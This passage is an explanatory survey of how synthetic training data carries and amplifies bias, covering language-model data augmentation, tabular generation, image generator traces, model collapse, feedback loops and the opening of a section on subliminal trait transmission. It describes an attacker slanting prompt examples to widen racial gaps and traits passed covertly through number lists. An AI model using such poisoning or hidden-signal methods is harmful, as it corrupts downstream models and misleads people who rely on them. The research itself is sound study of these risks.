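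In practice, a lender also knows applicants' incomes and debts, so scores vary from one applicant to another. Suppose the true chances of repayment in B range evenly from 60% to 100%, and the generated records lower every score by 16 points. A correct model would approve 62.5% of B's applicants, while the biased one approves 22.5%. The biased model no longer refuses everyone in B, but it still refuses nearly two-thirds of those who should have got a loan.

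Language models can apply a cut-off too. If a model always writes its most probable next word, a small change in probability near 50% can change which word it writes. For example, generated data that raises the probability of "she" from 45% to 55% in sentences about some occupation would take the model from never writing "she" there to always writing it. This is one way a single round can cause bias amplification, in which the downstream model ends up more biased than its training data.

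### Filling gaps with generated data

Developers add the most generated data where real data is scarce, so $s(x)$ is large there. The generator also tends to be least reliable there, so $g(x)-p(x)$ is large too. The learned error is the product of the two, so filling gaps with generated data tends to add the most bias where there is the least real data.

Adding examples of a small group can still help. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses a classifier that applies one rule to two groups and does not take group membership as an input. If one group supplies few positive cases, the other cases largely determine the decision boundary, and the rule can miss many of that group's positive cases even when the dataset is very large. Adding examples until every combination of group and label is equally common can reduce the equal-opportunity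 gap.

Ma and colleagues separate the benefit of balance from the harm of imperfect generation by comparing each augmented dataset with one from a perfect generator. Their guarantee that the gap approaches that of an ideal balanced dataset holds only if the sample grows and the generator's error shrinks to zero. Balancing the data doesn't help in the lending example, because the model is given each applicant's group and learns a separate rate for each. If the lender had given B the same weight by counting each of B's 200 real records five times, the learned rate would have stayed at 80%.

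*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* has a general version of this comparison. Suppose a developer adds generated examples of a rare class that makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data, and the added examples amount to a further $w$. The model's log-odds for that class (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) then change by

$$\delta(x) = \log\frac{\pi+w}{\pi} + r(x).$$

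The constant is what the developer would get by giving the real examples more weight. The remainder $r(x)$ is zero everywhere only if the generator reproduces the rare class's true distribution. Otherwise, it distorts the model in ways that adjusting the cut-off can't undo. The researchers tested 91 methods of generating such examples and found a median F1 improvement below 0.01 over the best simple alternative, such as reweighting or moving the cut-off. F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

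However, moving the cut-off can't help when a model is too simple to rank cases correctly, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) shows that good generated examples can correct these ranking errors by changing what training emphasizes. But the conditions for this are hard to check in practice because they depend on the true distributions.

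Generated data can also reduce random error. A sample of 200 borrowers with an 80% repayment rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the lender's real data on B could easily have shown 76% or 84%. Adding 800 generated records makes the estimate steadier but brings in four-fifths of the generator's bias. The added records reduce mean squared error, which counts both random error and bias, only if the generator's repayment rate is within about 3 points of the truth, and the generator in the example was 20 points off.

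Other analyses find the same trade-off in more general settings. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) divides the effect of generated examples into the useful coverage they add and the random and systematic errors in their labels. It concludes that coverage alone can't show whether adding them is worthwhile. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) proves that there is a best ratio of synthetic to real data, which depends on how far apart the two distributions are. A good generator helps developers most when they have little real data, but that shortage also makes it harder to check how good the generator is.

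### Bias inheritance in language models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested how training on generated text affects a language model's treatment of different groups. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write training examples, then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of generated and real examples. Generated examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of each mixture.

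The real examples for gender were biographies of people in six occupations, taken from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers of men and women. Those for culture came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions and the answers people gave in different countries. The cultural tests covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish.

The researchers produced six types of bias by varying their prompts. Each prompt described one person or compared two, and it conveyed identity through one stated trait, several traits together or only a name. For example, some prompts placed two people in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". For gender, the researchers added a neutral prompt that gave only the occupation.

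They then measured the effect on ten tasks:

| Tasks | Effect of adding generated examples |
|---|---|
| Identifying an occupation from a biography | Accuracy rose for men and fell for women |
| Recommending a salary | Salaries rose for both sexes, but generally more for men |
| Choosing whom to hire | Spanish names gained, especially men's, and Arabic names lost |
| Detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgarity | Scores generally improved at shares of 10% and 20% |
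| Detecting social bias and abusive language | Scores fell, and fell further as the share grew |
| Writing stories about named characters | Negative adjectives became more common for Arabic characters at shares of 20% and 50%, and less common for Spanish ones at every share |

The result for occupations held for every type of bias and at every share of generated data, including 5%. Across the gender tasks, prompts did the most harm when they openly compared people by a stated trait or when they described one person and gave only a name.

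Most of the bias in this experiment came from the researchers' prompts, which asked for a comparison between a man and a woman. Few developers would ask for that when they want biographies, so this bias is weak evidence about ordinary generated text. In the hiring test, the model read that the candidates had similar qualifications, then chose one of eight names, a man's and a woman's from each culture. The hiring result is harder to dismiss because the largest disparities followed training on biographies from the neutral prompt, the one most like a developer's normal request.

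With that prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every occupation except architect, so a shortage of women in the generated text can't explain the lower accuracy for women. How the generator describes women in each occupation may matter more than how many it describes, although the researchers didn't test this separately. They suggest that the model's original training data contained more men and more occupations associated with men, and that the generated examples strengthened those associations.

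Scores improved on loosely related tasks such as spam detection, which depends little on how a model represents Spanish or Arabic culture. For these tasks, added text can make the model more adaptable without the slant doing much damage. Detecting misogyny or homophobia depends directly on judgements about groups, and even a small share of generated text lowered those scores. An average across tasks could show a benefit while the model got worse at the tasks where bias matters most.

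The main models trained on their own output, so the experiment doesn't show bias passing from one model into another that lacked it. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on real examples. Training on those examples shifts a model away from its earlier behavior, and replacing some of them with the model's own output makes the shift smaller, as the weighted average implies. The average doesn't explain the hiring and salary results, because the gender training data contained only questions about occupations. Those effects must have spread through the parameters that the tasks share.

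The direction of the bias also varied between models. In a larger test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the researchers replaced half of the 89,600 examples with generated ones. Recommended salaries and hiring rates then rose for women and fell for men. A DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters shifted the same way. Four Qwen models instead shifted in favour of men, and their salary gap generally widened with model size.

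Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier training for fairness had made GPT-4o-mini favour women, and that its own output reinforced this. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the other results if each model's examples reinforce whatever leaning the model already has. A developer who knows only that some of the training data is synthetic can't predict which group will be disadvantaged.

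### Skewed examples in the prompt

A generator can also pick up bias from the examples in its prompt. Developers with small datasets often show a language model a few dozen real rows and ask for thousands more like them. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models generated 5,000 rows from prompts containing 20 to 100 examples.

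When the researchers increased the proportion of Black people in the examples, the proportion in the generated rows rose almost in a straight line. The effect was stronger with more examples. As a rough model, they describe the output as another weighted average,

$$D_{\text{output}} \approx (1-\alpha_k)\,D_{\text{prior}} + \alpha_k\,\Phi(D_{\text{examples}}),$$

where $D_{\text{prior}}$ is what the model would generate without examples, $\Phi$ is the way the model transforms the examples it sees, and the weight $\alpha_k$ grows with the number of examples $k$. More examples normally make generated data more faithful. If the examples are skewed, they make it more faithful to the skew.

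The models copied relationships between traits as well as proportions. The researchers varied the share of women in the examples who had high incomes and kept the share for men at 50%. The share among generated women followed the change, while the share among generated men stayed near 50%. In another test, the examples raised the high-income rate for Black women and White men and lowered it for White women and Black men, so that comparing by race or sex alone would hide much of the pattern. The generated data reproduced this pattern too.

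Recasens and colleagues then studied how the bias affects downstream models. They imagined an attacker who controls some of the 80 examples in a shared prompt and fills them with plausible but slanted records. They trained a random forest, a standard type of classifier, on the generated rows and tested it on real data. The table shows their results for COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, where the attack targeted African American defendants. The gap is the difference between these defendants and others in how often the classifier predicted a given outcome.

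| Generator | Gap with no slanted examples | Gap with 30% slanted | Gap with 60% slanted | F1 with none | F1 with 60% slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 12 points | 32 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 points | 27 | 35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 points | 27 | 43 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 34 points | 43 | 57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The gap grew with every generator, while F1 hardly changed. A classifier trained on real data had a gap of 13 points and an F1 of 0.62. Leaving race out of the classifier's inputs reduced but didn't remove the effect of the attack, probably because the slanted records also tied race and reoffending to other features, such as the number of earlier convictions.

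Results on the other datasets were less uniform. On a diabetes dataset, the same kind of attack reduced the downstream gap for all four generators, because the original gap ran in the opposite direction and the slanted examples partly cancelled it. On census income data, the gap with Mixtral and Qwen grew at 30% and shrank again at 60%. The generated data followed the prompt much more consistently than the downstream predictions did.

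Some individual figures also need caution. In a separate comparison of classifiers on Granite's COMPAS data, the paper gives a random forest a starting gap of 52 points, rather than the 12 reported elsewhere, for what appears to be the same set-up. The attack reduced that gap to 41 points but made the three other classifiers more unequal. The nearly linear relationship between bias in the examples and bias in the generated rows is a firmer finding because it held across four models.

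### Traces of the generator in images

The weighted average assumes that the model can't tell generated examples from real ones. If it can, it may learn separate answers for the two, and the generator's mistakes then have less effect on the model's predictions for real inputs. In the lending example, a model that recognised the generated records by a formatting quirk could learn a 60% rate for records with the quirk and 80% for those without it. But if the generator supplies more examples of some classes than others, the model can also use the quirk to predict the class.

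*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a classifier could separate real from synthetic images almost perfectly for all four image generators it tested. When synthetic and real images differ this much, training on more synthetic images doesn't close the gap in performance on real ones. Even so, models that did better on synthetic test images usually did better on real ones too, so the worst case that theory allows isn't typical.

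*The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, 2024) describes an industrial case where this went badly. Companies attach security labels to products to prove the products are genuine, and a diagonal grid appears on a label when someone peels it off. A classifier has to detect the grid in photographs taken by customers. The researchers trained it on different combinations of real and synthetic photographs and always tested it on real ones. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on intact and peeled labels, so guessing gives 50%.

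The classifier reached 91% when trained on real photographs of both intact and peeled labels, and 81% to 83% when trained on synthetic photographs of both. When the intact labels were synthetic and the peeled ones real, it reached only 50% to 76%, even though half of its training photographs were real. It classified most of the real test photographs as peeled, including at least 58% of the intact ones. Every training photograph without a generator's traces had shown a peeled label, so the classifier had learned to treat a real photograph as a sign of peeling.

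The researchers made the traces visible by comparing the average frequency patterns of synthetic and real images. One generator, BicycleGAN, left a distinct grid in these patterns, probably because of how it enlarges images. Two techniques for removing the traces barely changed them and generally made the classifier worse. The photographs had looked convincing at first glance, so visual quality was also a poor guide to whether they contained traces.

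*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) considers models that learn new classes in stages, with generated images standing in for the classes they learned earlier. The generator's parameters stay fixed, so its artefacts are similar whether the image shows a dog or a lorry. A model can then use these artefacts, rather than the objects shown, to separate old classes from new ones.

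The same problem affects attempts to balance a dataset. Suppose most landbirds in real photographs are on land and most waterbirds are on water. A developer adds synthetic landbirds on water and synthetic waterbirds on land until all four combinations are equally common. Background alone no longer predicts the type of bird, but background and source together do, because a bird on water is probably a landbird if the picture is synthetic and a waterbird if it is real.

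*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) uses this example and proves that no choice of added synthetic images can avoid the problem. This is because the real photographs are still in the dataset, and the original link between bird and background is unchanged in them. A model that can tell real photographs from synthetic ones can keep using that link, and the photographs it is used on will be real.

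Their remedy is to train the model first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones. Each stage has only one source, so the model can't use source as a clue. They compared methods by accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and background in a set of animal photographs. Filling the gaps with synthetic images raised accuracy from 30.6% with real photographs alone to 59.5%, despite the shortcut. Training in two stages raised it to 72.6%.

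*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier may learn signs of an image's source instead of signs of a tumour, and that this risk grows with the proportion of synthetic images. Two-stage training reduces the risk, but its results still depend on the synthetic images the generator supplies. When Qraitem and colleagues gave the synthetic images the same imbalance as the real ones, worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity faces was 69.6%, compared with 82.3% when the synthetic images were balanced.

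## When the bias grows over repeated rounds of training

A model trained on generated data often becomes a generator itself. Its output reaches the web or the next training set, another model learns from it, and the cycle repeats. Suppose a generator writes biographies in which 4% of nurses are men, when the real share is 12%. A model trained on those biographies has inherited the bias if it also writes 4%, and amplified it if it writes 2%. Model collapse is a broader failure in which male nurses and other rare cases disappear altogether, and eventually the biographies of everyone else get worse too.

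Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated collapse in language models and two simpler kinds of generator in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which the "tails" of the original distribution (its rare cases) vanish. Researchers define collapse in several ways, which *Context Collapse* (2026) lists. Under the strictest definition, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone counts as collapse. Some disagreements about whether collapse is avoidable are therefore partly about how to define it.

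According to the weighted average that describes a single round, a model inherits the existing bias but doesn't increase it. The bias can grow from round to round only if something else adds to it.

### Rare cases lost in sampling

If a kind of case makes up 1% of the population, a training set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no such cases ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A model that reproduces the frequencies in a training set without them will never generate one, and no later model trained only on that model's output can recover them.

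This can happen even if no model in the chain has any systematic tendency to neglect rare cases. Let $p_0$ be the real share of men among nurses, and suppose each model learns the share exactly from $n$ examples that the previous model generated. Each new sample adds a random error. These errors accumulate, because every model takes the last sample as the truth, and while the number of rounds $t$ is small compared with $n$, the variance of the share is about

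$$\mathrm{Var}(p_t) \approx t\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 examples per round and a true share of 12%, the typical error is about 1 percentage point after one round and 5 points after 25, because each round's random error carries over as a bias into every later round. The share is as likely to drift up as down, but if it reaches zero it stays there.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this statistical approximation error and lists two other errors that build up alongside it. A model may be too simple to represent the data, or its training may fail to find the best fit. Such errors can push the model in the same direction every time. For *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), researchers trained image generators on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines. The shallowest generator nearly matched those proportions, while deeper ones produced too many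 sixes after a single round.

### Decoding that favours the likely answer

The decoding rule that turns a model's probabilities into words or labels can affect whether a bias grows. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. In the training data, two-thirds of these photographs are labelled "nurse". A classifier that always picks the most probable label will call all of these women nurses, which also minimizes its mistakes. If its labels go into the next training set, the share of photographs labelled "nurse" rises. A classifier that draws labels at random according to its probabilities would keep the share at two-thirds.

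Text generators usually work somewhere between these extremes. Many have a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a choice between two answers, the odds in the next round are then

$$o_{t+1} = o_t^{\,1/T},$$

if each model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, so the share of nurses goes from 67% to 99.6% in three rounds. At 0.9 it would reach only about 76% after five. Real generators apply the temperature to each token rather than to the whole choice, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size.

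Taori and Hashimoto tested two decoding rules on sentence completion with GPT-2, a small language model. In each of 13 rounds, the model supplied 80% of the new examples. They counted quotation marks per completion as an indicator of repetitive text. The count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from among the likelier ones, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable completion.

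The same loop made the text less toxic. About 23% of the original sentences were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's completions, and with beam search this fell to 11.5%. Most developers would welcome that change, but it counts as amplification because it moves the output further from the original text. Anyone who doesn't compare the output with real records can mistake a growing bias for an improvement.

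### Predictions that become the next round's labels

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, combined these effects in one framework and measured how they affect different groups of people. They built two kinds of chains of models. In the first, a fixed generator supplies the images and each classifier learns from the labels its predecessor gave them, so only the labels can drift. In the second, the images can drift too, because each generator trains on its predecessor's images. Each classifier then learns from the current generator's images, labeled by the previous classifier.

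The experiments used two sets of coloured digits, in which colour stood in for a social group, and two sets of faces. On the digits, chains of classifiers lost 10% to 15% of their accuracy over 40 rounds. On the harder digit set, both main measures of unfairness also rose by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best-known result comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers predicted whether a face was labelled attractive. When both the images and the labels drifted, accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority gender's share of the generated faces fell to zero.

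That result came from what Wyllie and colleagues describe as a worst case, in which all the training data was synthetic and came from the immediately preceding models. The CelebA classifiers performed poorly from the start, and the generated faces became useless for training within one to five rounds. The minority group therefore disappeared from images that were already deteriorating, and the researchers relied on another classifier to count the minority faces that remained. When they used an even mix of real and synthetic data on the coloured digits, the collapse was much slower.

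Collapse didn't always favour the majority either. On one digit set, the images converged on something like an 8, a digit in the favoured class, but the two colour groups stayed fairly balanced. On the other, images in both the majority group and the favoured class came to make up 60% of each batch. On FairFace, a collection of faces with a fairly even racial mix, the images deteriorated while the groups stayed balanced.

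Classifiers that inherited labels from their immediate predecessors unexpectedly ended up 10 to 20 points more accurate than those that kept using the first labeller's labels, because the digits drifted so far from their original appearance that the first labeller could no longer recognise them. But the classifiers with inherited labels were also much less fair, by 0.6 on one of the digit sets.

Wyllie and colleagues also scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, as an evaluator might if they didn't know where the labels came from. Accuracy was close to 100% and measured unfairness close to zero, because each classifier had learned to reproduce those labels. The researchers also tested a repair that resamples each training batch to balance the groups.

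### The fairness-collapse experiment

Proskurina and colleagues looked for a similar loop in a language model. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on their 27,752 human-written biographies, then ran five rounds of training on biographies it generated. They call the result "fairness collapse", meaning that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear.

They generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote about 52% of each text on average. In few-shot generation, it was given three human biographies as examples and told to write a new one for a given occupation. They also varied what carried over between rounds. The recursive runs kept training the same model from round to round. In the iterative runs, training restarted from the same point each time, so only the generated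 text carried over.

The researchers mainly measured the equal-opportunity gap between men and women on held-out human biographies. They calculated it for each occupation and combined the results into a root mean square, which gives extra weight to the largest gaps. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from medicine to law, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

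Each cell below gives the gap in percentage points, followed by the MMLU score. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text.

| Round | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, iterative | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 / 41.97 | 16.36 / 40.55 | 17.51 / 42.16 | 16.39 / 41.49 | 12.57 / 40.31 |
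| 2 | 15.37 / 39.54 | 18.82 / 38.80 | 17.40 / 40.26 | 16.44 / 40.68 | 11.31 / 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 / 35.54 | 15.64 / 29.23 | 14.15 / 39.94 | 18.15 / 39.83 | 12.44 / 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 / 33.82 | 13.93 / 26.85 | 18.34 / 39.27 | 19.66 / 39.42 | 12.57 / 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 / 32.08 | 13.45 / 24.63 | 17.92 / 39.14 | 18.90 / 37.31 | – |

The last column shows the control, in which the model kept training on the same human biographies. Its gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the increases in the other columns. In all 20 rounds with generated text, the gap was above its starting value.

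In the seeded recursive run, the gender difference in recognition changed steadily for some occupations and erratically for others. The model began by recognising male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses, and by round 5 the difference was 43 points. The difference for physicians, in favour of men, went from 5 points in round 3 to 44 in round 4 and back to 12 in round 5. If it had stayed at 5 points, the peak of 20.37 would have been about 18.6. The paper gives a single figure for each setting and round, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary, so changes of two or three points may be noise.

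### Whether bias rises before quality falls

Proskurina and colleagues base their claim about timing partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In the seeded recursive run, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap grew.

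But they calculated perplexity on the data the model had trained on in that round. A model can usually predict its own writing more easily than human writing, so the score can improve just because the text has become more predictable. The score also improved in the human-only control, to 12.01, as the model saw the same biographies repeatedly. Falling perplexity is therefore a poor measure here of how well the model still handled human language.

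MMLU is a better guide because its questions stay the same, but it shows a less clear pattern. In the seeded recursive run, the gap rose by 2.7 points in the first round, when the MMLU score had hardly moved. The gap then stayed about level for two rounds while MMLU fell to 35.54. The gap grew most in round 4, by which time MMLU had already gone through about two-thirds of its total decline.

In the few-shot recursive run, the gap peaked in round 2 and then returned almost to its starting value as the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. The gap for attorneys, for example, went from 44 points in round 2 to 0.2 in round 5. The gaps probably shrank because the model was using the biographies less, not because it had become fairer in any useful sense. Its accuracy at identifying occupations fell from 80% to 72%, and a model that picks the same occupation whatever the biography contains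 will treat men and women alike.

MMLU isn't a clean measure of model collapse in this experiment either. The score fell to 34.57 after four further rounds of training on human text and to 33.82 after four seeded recursive rounds, so most of the decline must come from training a small model only on biographies.

The iterative runs support the claim best. With seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.18 to 17.51 in one round while MMLU stayed at 42, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed the change. However, this gap didn't keep growing over the next four rounds, and only the few-shot iterative run came close to a steady rise. The first training on human biographies had also raised the gap, from 10.32 to 13.18.

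The other two bias tests gave conflicting results. On SoFA, which compares how likely a model finds stereotypes about different groups, the bias score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020 in the seeded recursive run. On CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a nearly identical one, the rate of stereotyped choices rose from 57.8% to 61.3% and then ended at 55.6%. The paper reports no human-only control for these two tests.

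The experiment is good evidence that generated text can widen a gender gap while general ability holds up, at least in one small model and one type of English text. The evidence that the gap compounds from round to round is much weaker.

### A ceiling on growth

Taori and Hashimoto found conditions under which bias can't grow without limit. In each round of their model, people label $m$ new examples, the latest model labels another $k$, and all of them join a growing dataset. Let $\delta$ be the most that training can add to the bias already in the data. If the dataset's bias has settled at some level $B$, the model's labels have a bias of at most $B+\delta$. The human labels count as unbiased, because the method measures bias relative to them. For the dataset to stay at $B$, the new examples must have the same average bias:

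$$B = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(B+\delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The model's own bias is then

$$B + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias stays below this ceiling in every round, provided $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. The ceiling is twice the bias that a single round of training adds if people supply half of the new labels, and five times that amount if they supply a fifth. If people supply none, there is no ceiling. The proof covers models that label real inputs, such as photographs, but not models that also generate the inputs. It also doesn't limit prejudice in the human labels.

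A small $\delta$ kept the feedback loop stable in their experiments. They trained an image classifier on a dataset in which half of the pictures showed dogs, then ran 90 rounds of feedback. The share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold.

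A second experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled as women. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so $\delta$ was about 20 points. Even when people supplied half of the labels, the ceiling was above 100%, so it set no limit on the bias. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when it supplied most of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In activities with mostly men, its predictions shifted towards men. Fresh human labels did little to reduce the bias because each round of training distorted the proportions so much.

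A developer can estimate $\delta$ before any loop begins by comparing the first model's output with its training data. Taori and Hashimoto did this, and the resulting upper bound held in most of their tests. It failed under beam search for the quotation marks, which increased by more than the formula allows.

Deliberately overtraining the language model also stabilised beam search, since a model that has nearly memorised its examples tends to reproduce their proportions. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on test text rose from 32 to 599, so few developers would use this method.

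### Experiments without steady growth

Several studies looked for amplification and found less regular changes in bias. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced increasing shares of two photograph collections with images from the generator Stable Diffusion, then trained image-recognition and captioning models on the results. Bias didn't rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. They suggest that flaws in the generated images, such as blurry faces, and biases already in the original photographs may explain this. The experiment simulates a web filling up with one generator's images, not a chain of generators that learn from one another.

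Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested repeated training in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*. Over as many as ten rounds, they retrained an image generator on a mixture of the original images and recent generated ones, then trained several classifiers on the same mixture. On images of coloured digits, the classifiers' accuracy generally improved and the standard fairness measures hardly changed, even when the colours in the original images were unevenly distributed.

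With CIFAR, a set of small photographs of animals and objects, one classifier lost up to 20% of its accuracy, yet the gaps in the classifiers' accuracy between subgroups shrank. Classifiers that had already been trained on another image collection more often became both less accurate and less fair. On a third dataset, chosen for its misleading backgrounds, all the classifiers came to rely less on the background.

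Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that each round multiplies the bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the classifier and the quality of the generated images. Bias grows if the factor is above one and shrinks if it is below one. They offer this as a conjecture and didn't estimate the factor, so it describes their results but doesn't predict new ones. Poor images can also reduce the measured bias by making the classifier worse for everybody, much as in the few-shot biographies.

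In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test on language models. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained models on text from their predecessors. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later counted as amplification.

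With ordinary training on generated answers or documents, traits mostly stayed constant or faded. Traits grew in only 12 of the 270 trials with documents, and small changes could reverse the growth. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost vanished by the sixth round. Larger amounts of data preserved traits without strengthening them, in one test for at least 20 rounds. When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated, as with one model that reached nearly the maximum score for optimism by answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

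The trait grew reliably under direct preference optimisation, a different kind of training in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The researchers treated the latest model's answers as good and the original model's answers as bad. When they kept training the same model from round to round, the trait often strengthened to an extreme, but the growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time.

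These results count against the idea that repeated training on generated text normally makes a trait stronger, but they don't rule out slower growth in social bias. A trait could gain 10 points without counting as amplification. The researchers had also planted these traits, whereas a gender gap reflects associations already present throughout the model. Restarting is an uncertain defence too, since in the biography experiment it reduced the peak when the text was seeded but not when it was few-shot.

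### Keeping real data in the mix

Many demonstrations of collapse throw away the old training data after every round and replace it with the latest model's output. A developer can instead keep the old data and add to it. In the example of the male nurses, suppose that each round adds $n$ generated biographies to a pool that started with $n$ real ones. The batch added when the pool reaches $t$ batches makes up only $1/t$ of it, so its random error has $1/t$ of the effect, and the total variance is

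$$\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}.$$

When batches of 1,000 biographies accumulate, the typical error never exceeds 1.3 percentage points, however many rounds there are. With replacement, it reached 5 points after 25 rounds. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) cites several studies in which accumulation prevented complete collapse, both in simple statistical models and in image generators.

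Accumulation is less effective against a systematic bias. Suppose every model adds the same bias $b$ to whatever it learned. After 24 generated batches, the total is $24b$ if each batch replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, the bias of the pool is

$$b\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{25}\right) \approx 2.8\,b.$$

That is far better, but the sum has no upper limit, so the bias keeps growing slowly. Capping the bias takes a continuing supply of fresh real records, as in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. A checker can also stop the bias from growing, but the model then takes on the checker's errors.

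*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) examines how much real data is needed to prevent collapse when the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution are estimated repeatedly. In this setting, any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and so does a share that shrinks towards zero slowly enough. However, the estimates take longer to approach the truth as the share gets smaller, so they may not get close within the limited number of models that developers train.

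*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum rate of human data for models that choose among a fixed set of options, as language models do with tokens. An earlier minimum could become meaningless when there were very many options. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This warning is compatible with the other results if "collapse" means any lasting loss of performance, but not if it means forgetting the original distribution entirely.

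A result for the whole distribution may also not hold for a particular group or skill. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a language model trained on accumulated synthetic data and tested on school mathematics problems. Skills that were already strong tended to improve, while weak ones got worse.

Zhang, Du and Luhan found a less visible loss in small image generators. In every round, they mixed fresh real images with the previous generator's output, and in many of their tests they also added random noise to some of the generated images. In one test on pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still identified more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise can push images of other items just over the boundary into the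 "bag" category while it scatters the typical bags, so a developer who only counted bags would have missed this loss.

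## Traits that pass through data that never mention them

The gender gap in the biography experiments came from text about men and women, so an auditor with real biographies for comparison would know where to look. A model can also acquire a trait from generated data on an unrelated subject. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). They told a language model that it loved owls and asked it for lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the same model on those numbers, that copy began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

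The full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Other groups have since reproduced the effect, but they disagree about what causes it and how easily it disappears.

### The number experiment

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Cloud and colleagues took GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave it a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that precede the user's message. The prompt told the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This was the generator.
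2. They asked the generator to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 answers.
3. A program discarded every answer that broke the required number format, which removed 23% to 38% of them. The researchers kept a random 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those answers, without the system prompt. This was the downstream model.
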